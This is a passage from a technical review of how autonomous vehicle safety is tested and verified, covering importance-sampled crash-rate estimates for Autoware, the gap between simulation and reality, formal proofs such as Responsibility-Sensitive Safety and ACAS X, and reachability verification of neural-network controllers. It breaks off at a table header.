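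The group repeated the exercise with a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

### The Michigan assessment

Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, turned this work into an assessment that outsiders could run without access to a system's internal workings. They presented it in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026) and applied it to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Part II* (2026).

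The assessment begins with a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a human driving test and has scenarios for 14 skills. To test how the software responds when another car cuts in, the researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and graded possible cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99% of the recorded drivers used. The researchers left out trivial cases and those where a crash was unavoidable, and sampled the riskier cases more densely. The software drove each case three times and failed the whole skill if it collided in any run.

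Autoware passed 6 of the 14.

| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane | 71% |
| Respond to a left-turning vehicle | 56% |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turn right | 32% |
| Merge into a roundabout | 7% |
| Respond to a right-turning vehicle | 3% |
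| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 3% |
| The six skills passed: cut-ins, following, encroachment from the same direction, pedestrians at crosswalks, partly blocked lanes and traffic lights | 0% |

Results with the same verdict differ widely. Autoware failed the left turn because of 7 collisions in 273 runs. It passed the cut-in test even though it over-reacted to 81% of the cut-ins, and heavy braking can cause a rear-end crash.

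Passing the test is also weaker evidence of safety than the researchers' 95% confidence level for their sample of cases suggests. The calculation assumes that a car that handles one case will probably handle similar ones. That assumption can fail for software, because a small change in the situation may trigger a different decision.

The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in continuous traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, with its six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. They modelled ordinary driving on recorded human behaviour and added mistakes. At every time step, each simulated driver had a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which led to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and other conflicts. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times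 per million miles, compared with a rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records.

Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps among these drivers, while the simulator made their dangerous manoeuvres more common. Autoware's estimated crash rate was one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The two rates may be based on slightly different ways of counting crashes, but that hardly matters with a gap this large.

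At such a high crash rate, ordinary simulation would also have produced a crash every few hundred miles, so this is not a demanding test of importance sampling. The 2023 experiments are better evidence for the method because they dealt with far rarer crashes. The high crash rate also does not apply to commercial robotaxis, and the researchers note that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system.

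The laps also exposed faults that nobody had set out to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in its manual.

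The researchers also ran trials on the real Mcity track, but only to demonstrate that the method works there. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5, faced ten cases at about 20 miles an hour in which low robotic platforms moved a dummy car or child into its path. It passed all ten, but a car that fails one such case in four would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among virtual cars and had various virtual crashes, including one with a car that ran a red light.

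### What the crash rate depends on

Importance sampling corrects for the changes engineers make to simulated traffic, but not for differences between the traffic model and real traffic. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as drivers in the model, the true crash rate in the earlier example is twice the estimate, however many trips the engineers simulate.

The agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 is weaker evidence for the Michigan model than it seems, because it partly results from tuning. Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of the simulated mistakes and reran the traffic until the frequencies of the crash types fitted the records. An independent test would be to predict the crash rate in a town whose records were not used in the tuning. The model also produces crashes in only one way, by having a driver overlook one nearby car, while real drivers sometimes fall asleep and drift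 off the road. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times, and they accept that reproducing human driving over long periods remains difficult.

The simulator makes manoeuvres more common if they are likely to cause a crash, but it estimates that likelihood using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. If Autoware fails in a situation that people handle easily, the simulator won't make that situation more frequent, so the failure can stay hidden, like the unsuspected fault in the example.

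The Michigan tests were also limited to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, on streets with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that describes scenarios in six layers, but their simulations mainly varied two, the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles. The other layers include temporary changes such as roadworks and environmental conditions such as weather.

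Some events are missing from a simulator because nobody thought of them. The roundabout fault was new to Autoware's developers, but the simulator already contained the ordinary elements that combined to cause it. A simulator without chains, however, could not have revealed that a car drives into chains across car park entrances. Missing events have *p*(*x*) = 0 in the formula, so they add nothing to the estimate, and nothing in the result shows that they were left out.

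### Do simulated failures recur in reality?

A simulator can mislead engineers in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes as false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulator is more forgiving than reality and misses real failures. False alarms are simulated failures that do not happen in reality.

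In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) observed both with a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving system was modular, with separate software for lidar obstacle detection, planning and control. The other was end-to-end, with a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The researchers ran matching tests in reality, in simulation and in mixed reality, where a computer inserts virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. Both systems completed an easy course every time. The table gives the failures on a harder course and in a room where the end-to-end system had not been trained.

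| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, harder course, with exact obstacle positions supplied | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Not tested |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The tests produced seven failures in reality and five in simulation, with none in common. The numbers are small, and results from a model car may not apply to robotaxis. But the simulation missed the real failures because its lidar data was too clean to cause the detection errors behind them. When the researchers bypassed the modular system's perception software and supplied the obstacles' exact positions (second row), the failures disappeared, and the gap between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

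Practitioners likewise told Song and colleagues that they judge whether a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. One that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. This distinction also matters for the Michigan result, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, both in the simulated laps and on the track. This avoided the least realistic part of simulation, but the crash rate leaves out every crash that a missed or misplaced object would have caused.

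In the drone study, the researchers tried to reproduce six of the eight simulated faults with a real drone. They left out one that was unsafe to try and one that depended on satellite conditions they couldn't control. Four of the six recurred. In one flight, the drone switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over. The other two faults both involved the geofence (a virtual boundary the drone should not cross), which the simulator represented poorly.

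Sorokin and colleagues checked failures by repeating them in other simulators, which takes fewer resources than a real test. On average, only 47% of the failures that a search found with one simulator also occurred in the other two. The figure rose to 70% when the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which they agreed. Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a real test, because they may share the same simplifications.

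These studies cover model cars, one drone system and lane-keeping software, so they don't establish a general recurrence rate. The wider literature doesn't provide one either. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 of the 235 measured more than one kind of difference, such as differences in both sensor data and driving behaviour, and even those measurements don't establish which differences change a test's outcome.

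False alarms waste some effort, but engineers can rule them out by repeating simulated failures on a test track. False confidence is more dangerous, and it is harder to detect because there is no failure to repeat. To find it, engineers also have to repeat on the track a sample of the tests that the car passed in simulation, using its real sensors.

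## What does a mathematical proof of safe behaviour establish?

A car's speed and its distance from an obstacle can take infinitely many values, so no finite number of tests can cover them all, as Platzer points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012). A mathematical proof can cover all of these values because it is about a model of the car rather than the car itself.

A proof of safe behaviour starts with a model of the machine and its surroundings, including how hard the machine can brake, how often it makes decisions and what nearby objects may do. It also needs a precise requirement, for example that the distance to every obstacle stays above zero. The proof then shows that everything the model allows the machine to do meets the requirement. This conclusion is certain, but it applies only if the machine and its surroundings fit the model.

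### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checkers can search all the states a model can reach for any that break a safety requirement. The search needs little human help, but the number of states grows very quickly with the number of components. A robot with 20 components, each of which can be in any of 10 states, has up to 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. Checking a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years. Researchers call this state-space explosion and can reduce it by, for example, merging states whose differences don't affect the requirement.

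Theorem proving derives the requirement from the model by rules of logic, while a program checks every step. The speed can remain a symbol, *v*, so a single proof covers every speed. However, a person often has to supply the main idea of the proof. The checking program can also contain errors, so its designers keep the critical part small. In KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University, that part has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, according to Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). KeYmaera X still relies on outside software, such as Mathematica, for much of its arithmetic.

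Theorem proving has an advantage over model checking for moving machines because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Platzer's 2012 survey explains that an exhaustive search of such a model generally never finishes, even for very simple classes of system. Model checkers must therefore approximate the motion, and a failure they report may result from the approximation.

### Models that combine decisions and motion

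A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines sudden changes with continuous ones. A car's computer switches from accelerating to braking in an instant, while the car's speed and position change smoothly. Engineers have to model both together, because a decision can make a crash unavoidable well before it happens. A car that accelerates a moment too long may still be some distance from the car in front when braking can no longer prevent a crash.

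Differential dynamic logic is a language for making and proving statements about hybrid systems. Engineers write the model as a short program that includes the equations of motion. For a car approaching an obstacle, the program could be:

1. Brake, or accelerate if the obstacle is far enough away.
2. Move according to the laws of motion for at most *e* seconds.
3. Repeat any number of times.

When the obstacle is far enough away, the program permits either choice in step 1. A proof about the program therefore covers every controller that follows the rule, however it chooses between the options. If engineers replace the planning software, the proof still applies as long as the new software follows the rule.

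The safety statement *P* → [*car*] *Q* means that if *P* is true at the start, *Q* is true after every possible run of the program *car*. A second form, ⟨*car*⟩ *Q*, means that *Q* is true after at least one run. Researchers need the second form because a car that never moves meets any requirement to avoid stationary obstacles. A misprint in Platzer's 2012 paper illustrates this. It reverses a subtraction in the condition for accelerating, so a car that followed the printed condition could only brake and would never set off, yet the safety statement would still be true of it.

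### A proof that a car stops in time

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a series of theorems about robots that avoid obstacles. The simplest concerns stationary obstacles, and its main idea is easiest to follow on a straight road.

A car is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*. It can brake at a rate *b* and accelerate at a rate *a*, and it makes a new decision at least every *e* seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

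*d* > *v*²/2*b* + (*a*/*b* + 1)(*ae*²/2 + *ev*).

This distance allows for the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the full *e* seconds and then has to stop. Take a car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and decides every half second. Before its next decision, it can travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. It then needs another 36.75 metres to stop, which makes 47 metres in total, as the formula gives.

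The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Here the invariant is

*d* > *v*²/2*b*,

which means that the obstacle is further away than the car's stopping distance. This is true at the start if the car is stationary and not touching the obstacle. The remaining task is to show that no single pass through the program can make it false. There are three cases.

- **The car stays stationary.** Neither side of the inequality changes.
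- **The car brakes.** As its speed falls from *v* to *w*, it uses up (*v*² − *w*²)/2*b* of road. Its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the margin between the two stays the same.
- **The car accelerates.** After *t* seconds, its distance from the obstacle is *d* − (*vt* + *at*²/2) and its stopping distance is (*v* + *at*)²/2*b*. The rule for accelerating ensures that the first is still larger than the second after *e* seconds. At any earlier moment the car has used less road and is moving more slowly, so the first is larger then too.

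The invariant is therefore true after any number of passes. Since the stopping distance is never negative, the distance to the obstacle stays above zero, so the car never hits it.

If the same car starts 47.5 metres away, the rule lets it accelerate. Half a second later it is 37.25 metres away, with a stopping distance of 36.75 metres. It would need just over 51 metres to accelerate again, so it has to brake, and it stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

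The requirement itself, *d* > 0, would not work as an invariant. A car one metre from the obstacle and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second meets the requirement now but is certain to break it. Finding a condition strong enough to stay true once it holds is often the difficult part of a proof.

### Wet roads and wrong distances

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². The controller still calculates with 6 m/s², so it accelerates when the obstacle is 47.5 metres away, as before. Half a second later the car needs 73.5 metres to stop but has only 37.25, and it hits the obstacle at almost 15 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a braking rate that the car can't achieve on this road.

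A wrong distance estimate has a similar effect. If perception software overestimates the distance by six metres, as in the earlier example of the chain, an obstacle estimated to be 47.5 metres away is actually 41.5 metres away. On a dry road, the car accelerates, brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second.

Engineers can include errors like these in the model if they can set an upper bound on their size. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their theorem that allow for inaccurate positions and speeds, weak brakes and moving obstacles. The table applies their formulas to the car in the example.

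| What the model allows for | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|
| No errors, stationary obstacle | 47 m |
| Distance estimate up to 3 m too long | 50 m |
| Speed reading up to 1 m/s too low | 51 m |
| Obstacle that may approach at up to 2 m/s | 55 m |
| Brakes that may work at only half strength | 84 m |

For moving obstacles, the requirement also has to change, because a robot cannot prevent something from running into it. Mitsch and colleagues first proved that the robot always stops before any contact, which they call passive safety. This still allows the robot to stop where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid hitting it. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave the vehicle enough room to brake, but it depends on further assumptions about the vehicle's brakes and reaction time.

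Allowing for weak braking makes the car safe on the wet road, but it then has to keep 84 metres away on dry roads too, unless it can tell wet roads from dry ones. Engineers get the limits assumed in the proof from specifications or measurements, so the evidence for those limits is only as good as the tests behind it. If the distance error occasionally exceeds three metres, the proof no longer guarantees safety, though it can still support an estimate of how likely the car is to be safe.

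In the 2019 overview, Platzer uses a bouncing ball to show that a proof about a model may not hold for the real system. Renaming the file containing the proof from "bouncing-ball" to "car" would not make any car safer. Even for a ball, the proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, but every real ball loses some. Software that compares the machine with the model during operation can detect some of these mismatches.

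### Collision avoidance in the air

ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their rate of climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) explains that a direct proof about the software is impractical because the system chooses its advice from a table of scores with about 29 million regions, which would give at least half a trillion cases to check.

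Researchers instead worked out a safe region for each kind of advice, which is a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. The first resulting theorem, restated in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), is that no collision ever occurs if the aircraft starts in the safe region for its current advice and the system issues new advice only when the aircraft is in the safe region for that advice. The safe region has the same role as the 47-metre condition in the car example. The theorem does not establish that the real table's advice always meets the safe-region condition, so engineers have to check that separately.

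Whether ACAS X's advice is safe depends on how both pilots respond. In a simple case, two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The specification allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, so that aircraft is 100 feet higher about 10.6 seconds after the advice. The advice is therefore safe only if the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally until then. A pilot who takes eight seconds to react may climb too late. If the other pilot starts an identical climb at the same moment, the aircraft never separate vertically.

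The earlier proofs excluded that second possibility by assuming that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. In some of their models the other aircraft can change its rate of climb, and in one it can turn to a limited extent. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. Their conclusion is also weaker in one respect, because they proved only that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whereas the earlier proofs covered every permitted way of following the advice.

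### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No proof can show that a car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore require that the car never cause an accident and that it be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The researchers, from the driving technology company Mobileye, called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and based them on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They argue for RSS partly because developers who rely on test miles to show safety would have to start counting again after changing the planning software, whereas a proof about the rules would still apply if the new software followed them.

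An RSS rule consists of a condition and a "proper response", which the car must carry out when it is about to break the condition. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance of

*v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)²/2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*b*<sub>f</sub>,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and *a* is its maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>r</sub>, and the front car at a rate of at most *b*<sub>f</sub>. The proper response is for the rear car to brake.

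The first three terms add up to the stopping distance from the earlier proof, which is 47 metres for the same car with a half-second response time. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops. If that car is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², it covers 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 47 − 25 = 22 metres.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that this formula can miss a collision while both vehicles are still moving, because it compares only the places where they stop. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second approaches a lorry at 20. The lorry starts to brake at 4 m/s², and the car keeps its speed for half a second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of 21.25 metres. But from that distance, the front of the car would be 2.25 metres past the back of the lorry 3.5 seconds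 after the lorry starts braking, so the two would already have collided. The minimum safe distance is 23.5 metres.

This can happen only when the rear vehicle has better brakes than the front one. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, later used KeYmaera X to prove that the original formula prevents collisions between two cars in the same lane. Their invariant is that the rear car can always stop at or before the point where the front car would stop. Their model assumes that *b*<sub>r</sub> is smaller than *b*<sub>f</sub>, which excludes the lorry example. The theorem and the counterexample are therefore compatible, and anyone who applies the theorem to a real car has to check this assumption.

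Choosing a value for *b*<sub>f</sub> is difficult. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a guarantee for every possible car ahead would have to assume the strongest brakes in the world, which would require extremely long following distances. RSS instead uses a "reasonable and foreseeable" limit. Koopman and colleagues object that owners can fit better brakes and tyres, so any such limit may hold most of the time but not always.

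The rear car's braking is uncertain too. Its brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, and cornering uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking. Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre. If the front car is on dry road and the rear car is on a wet patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the minimum gap in the example rises from 22 metres to 59. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car could then follow more closely on a dry, flat road than on an icy hill. Some uncertainty would remain, because the car may misjudge which set applies.

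RSS also depends on other road users. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that its proofs require all road users, not only the automated car, to meet certain constraints. If another driver breaks these constraints, the car may crash without being responsible. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares a collision caused by a reckless cut-in to one caused by a comet. In a simulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a car braked hard for a pedestrian but still hit them, even though RSS classed its behaviour as proper at every moment. Waymo's crash statistics would count such a collision regardless of blame. A car can therefore follow RSS and still have a high crash rate if it often meets people who do not behave as the rules assume.

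### Traffic rules as formulas

A safe following distance is only one of the rules a car has to obey, and many of the others concern the order or timing of events. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give this example:

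G(*por* → (*sd* U *pos*)).

G means "always", U means "until", *por* means a pedestrian is on the road, *sd* means the car is slowing down, and *pos* means the pedestrian is on the pavement. The formula means that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement.

Read literally, the formula does not quite match the rule. A car that has already stopped for the pedestrian cannot slow down any further, so it violates the formula by waiting. "Until" normally also requires the second event to happen eventually, so if the pedestrian never leaves the road, the car violates the formula whatever it does. Engineers can correct both problems once they notice them, but a proof based on the uncorrected formula would establish the wrong property.

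This version of temporal logic covers only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, such as coming to a stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities, so a speed limit becomes

G<sub>[0,*T*]</sub>(*v*(*t*) < *v*<sub>max</sub>),

which means that the speed *v* stays below the limit from time 0 to time *T*. It can also measure how well a car complies. If the limit is 14 metres per second, a car that reaches 13 complies with a margin of 1, and a car that reaches 15 has a margin of −1. A search for failures can use this margin as its score, much as the lane-keeping tests described earlier used distance from the centre of the lane.

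Words such as "reasonable" are harder to convert into formulas because they do not refer to anything a car can measure. What counts as reasonable depends on the weather, the view ahead, the people nearby and what local drivers expect of each other. A court can consider these factors after an accident, but whoever writes the formula has to decide beforehand how they apply in every case. Even a plain verb can need a threshold. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a study of German traffic rules in which "accelerates" had to become "accelerates by more than a set limit".

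RSS replaces "reasonable care" with a few numbers, such as the response time and the braking rates. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that their values depend on traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to settle them with regulators. The choice is partly a value judgement, because longer gaps between cars make rear-end collisions less likely but also slow traffic. A proof can verify that a car keeps to the chosen numbers, but validation is needed to judge whether those numbers amount to reasonable care.

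Rules can also conflict. A car may have to cross a lane marking to give a pedestrian enough room, so engineers need to rank the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues use an example ranking in which keeping clear of pedestrians comes before staying in lane, which comes before obeying the speed limit. They found no consensus on how, or how far, automated vehicles should follow such rules.

### What researchers verify in practice

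Proofs about continuous motion are a small part of published work on robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies published between 2007 and 2024 that applied formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways to specify, design and check systems. The review began with 20,764 search results and ended with 181 relevant papers.

| Approach | Papers |
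|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Checking during operation | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Automatic construction of plans that meet a requirement | 17 |
| Automatic construction of controllers that meet a requirement | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

Some papers used more than one approach, and 31 combined different formal methods. In 117 papers, researchers modelled the system as a set of separate states with transitions between them. Only 12 used differential equations, the usual way to describe continuous motion. Temporal logic was the most common language for requirements, used in 90 papers, or 111 including probabilistic versions.

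These figures suggest that researchers more often verify a robot's decisions, such as which task to do next, than its physical movement. They can use a model made of separate states to prove that a robot never starts to move while its arm is extended, but to prove that it stops within 47 metres, they must first represent its motion accurately enough in those states. Azaiez and colleagues found more theorem proving in recent years and suggest that the limits of model checking may be one reason.

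The survey counts research papers, so it does not show how often companies use these methods. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye was running RSS in its test fleet, so there is at least some industrial use. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to systems with learned components, although the number of such papers has been rising since 2018.

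## Can verification cover neural networks that perceive and steer?

The proofs in the previous section cover rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the distance at which a car may accelerate. A neural network contains no such rules. It computes a command from an image or a measurement using thousands or billions of learned numbers, called parameters. A program called a verifier can still prove properties of a network by calculating limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. This works for small networks whose inputs are a few measured quantities. It is much harder for networks that take camera images, because the proof then needs some description of the images that could arrive.

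### Bounding a network's output

Take an invented braking network with one input and two neurons. The input *x* measures how urgently the car needs to brake, from 0 to 2. The first neuron outputs *x* and the second outputs *x* − 1, except that each outputs zero in place of a negative number. The brake command is the difference:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

The command rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, which is full braking.

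The simplest way to bound *y* is to find the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is correct but three times as wide as the true range, because the method pairs the first neuron's output at *x* = 0 with the second's at *x* = 2, although both neurons always receive the same *x*.

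Splitting the input range reduces the error. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero and *y* lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is between 1 and 2, the calculation gives a range of 0 to 2 for *y*. The combined range is now 0 to 2. Splitting the input range into four pieces instead of two would narrow it to 0 to 1.5.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on *x* by enclosing its output between two straight lines. For *x* between 0 and 2, the second neuron's output is never above *x*/2 and never below *x* − 1. So *y* is at least *x* − *x*/2, which is never negative, and at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. This gives the exact range of *y*, 0 to 1, without any splitting. The choice of lines matters, because zero is also a valid lower line for the second neuron but would give an upper limit of 2 for *y*.

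In larger networks the lines fit less well and the errors accumulate from layer to layer, so verifiers usually combine lines with splitting. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared straight lines with separate ranges on four simulated control tasks. The separate ranges gave final results 1.8 to 53 times as wide. The lines took at least ten times as long to calculate, but still only one or two seconds for each set of starting states.

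*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) defines a verifier as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Overestimating the range of commands a network can produce keeps a verifier sound but makes it incomplete, because when the estimated range includes a dangerous command, the verifier cannot tell whether the network can produce it.

### From commands to reachable sets

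To determine whether the car will stop in time, the verifier must combine the limits on the brake command with the equations of motion. It uses them to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the car could enter from the given starting states.

Suppose the car is 30 to 31 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s. It makes a decision every half second, and full braking slows it at 6 m/s². For simplicity, each new speed takes effect at the next step. After one step, the car is 25 to 26 metres away. If the braking command lies between 0 and 1, the speed is now between 7 and 10 m/s, and after another step the distance is between 20 and 22.5 metres. With the looser command range of −1 to 2, the speed would be between 4 and 13 m/s and the distance between 18.5 and 24 metres. After one second, the one-metre uncertainty has grown to 2.5 metres with the tight bounds and 5.5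 metres with the loose ones.

If the estimated set never touches the obstacle, no real run from those starting states can hit it. If the set does touch the obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come entirely from the overestimate.

The verifier can also work backwards from a crash, calculating all the states that could lead to one. Any starting state outside that backward set is safe. The verifier can also combine both directions. It calculates the forward set up to some intermediate moment and shows that this set doesn't overlap with the states from which a crash could still happen, so neither estimate has to cover the whole journey.

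### Why overestimates grow, and what splitting can do

Error arises partly because the calculation loses the connection between state and command. A car closer to the obstacle would normally brake harder, but a calculation with separate ranges for distance and braking also allows the closest car to brake the least. This enlarges the set of predicted states, and the next step starts from that set and adds its own error.

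Rounding also enlarges the estimated set. Many verifiers divide the possible states into a grid of cells. After each step, they mark every cell that the estimated set touches and continue from the whole of those cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) shows how serious this problem can be for an emergency-braking system, which has to stop a car before it reaches a stationary vehicle up to 60 metres ahead. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds.

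In the safest cell on this grid, the car is almost 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. In one step it can advance 1.5 centimetres, which may take it just over the edge of the next cell. The verifier marks that whole cell as reachable, so the next step starts up to 60 centimetres closer. Rounding also restores the speed the car has lost. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the estimated set includes a crash, even though the car in the model would have stopped within three centimetres.

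With this step-by-step method, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. They then joined several consecutive steps into one larger network and rounded only at the end. They proved 384 cells safe by joining two steps and 2,669 by joining three. Simulations showed that another 3,463 were unsafe, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three steps took too long to be practical.

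They also had the car make 10 decisions per second instead of 20. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, because there were fewer steps at which to round. This change made the system easier to verify but slightly less safe, with 1.7% more unsafe cells.

Splitting cells into smaller ones reduces both kinds of error but leads to the state-space explosion described earlier, since halving a cell in each of four quantities makes sixteen. Geng, Li and colleagues therefore split selectively. Some undecided cells contain both safe and unsafe states and can't be settled until a split separates the two. Others are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the estimate is too wide to show it. For these, the researchers split the quantity that most changes the controller's later commands. On a cart-and-pole balancing task with four quantities to track, this left 8% of the starting states undecided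 after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when they halved every quantity. On a braking task with four quantities, it still left 56% undecided.

### The problem with cameras

Verifying a network that works from images requires knowing which images can occur at each distance and speed. Cai and colleagues give the example of a requirement about "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Nobody can write down that set, because it depends on the other car's shape and paint, the weather, the position of the sun and everything else in view.

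Researchers can avoid this difficulty by starting from one known image. Luo and Liu verify networks that locate particular points on an object, such as a parked aircraft. They take a photograph and several altered copies, then prove that the network's predicted points stay close to the correct positions for every blend of those images. The proof covers only those blends, not a different aircraft or time of day.

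Another option, described by Mitra and colleagues, is to calculate the images from a three-dimensional model of the scene built from triangles. The method takes about an hour for scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, and a real street would need far more.

Two other approaches can cover a whole drive. One replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images. The other leaves images out of the proof and uses a statistical limit on the perception software's errors.

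### Replacing the camera with an image model

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced the image-model approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. Its inputs were the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. They connected the generator's output to the input of the network that guides the steering. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command, so a verifier can bound its output as it would for any other small network.

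The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every image the generator can produce. These images were only 8 by 16 pixels. The generator's training images came from a flight simulator. To judge how well the generator covered them, the researchers measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce.

Cai and colleagues used the same approach for their braking system, and later work tried to resolve the cells they left undecided. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) returned to the benchmark with a procedure that starts with simulation. For each cell, it runs thousands of simulations from random starting states and marks the cell unsafe if any of them ends in a crash. If none does, it calculates forward reachable sets,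 splitting the cell where necessary. It then tries joined steps and backward sets on whatever is still undecided.

| Version of the benchmark | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells shown unsafe | Undecided | Hours on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
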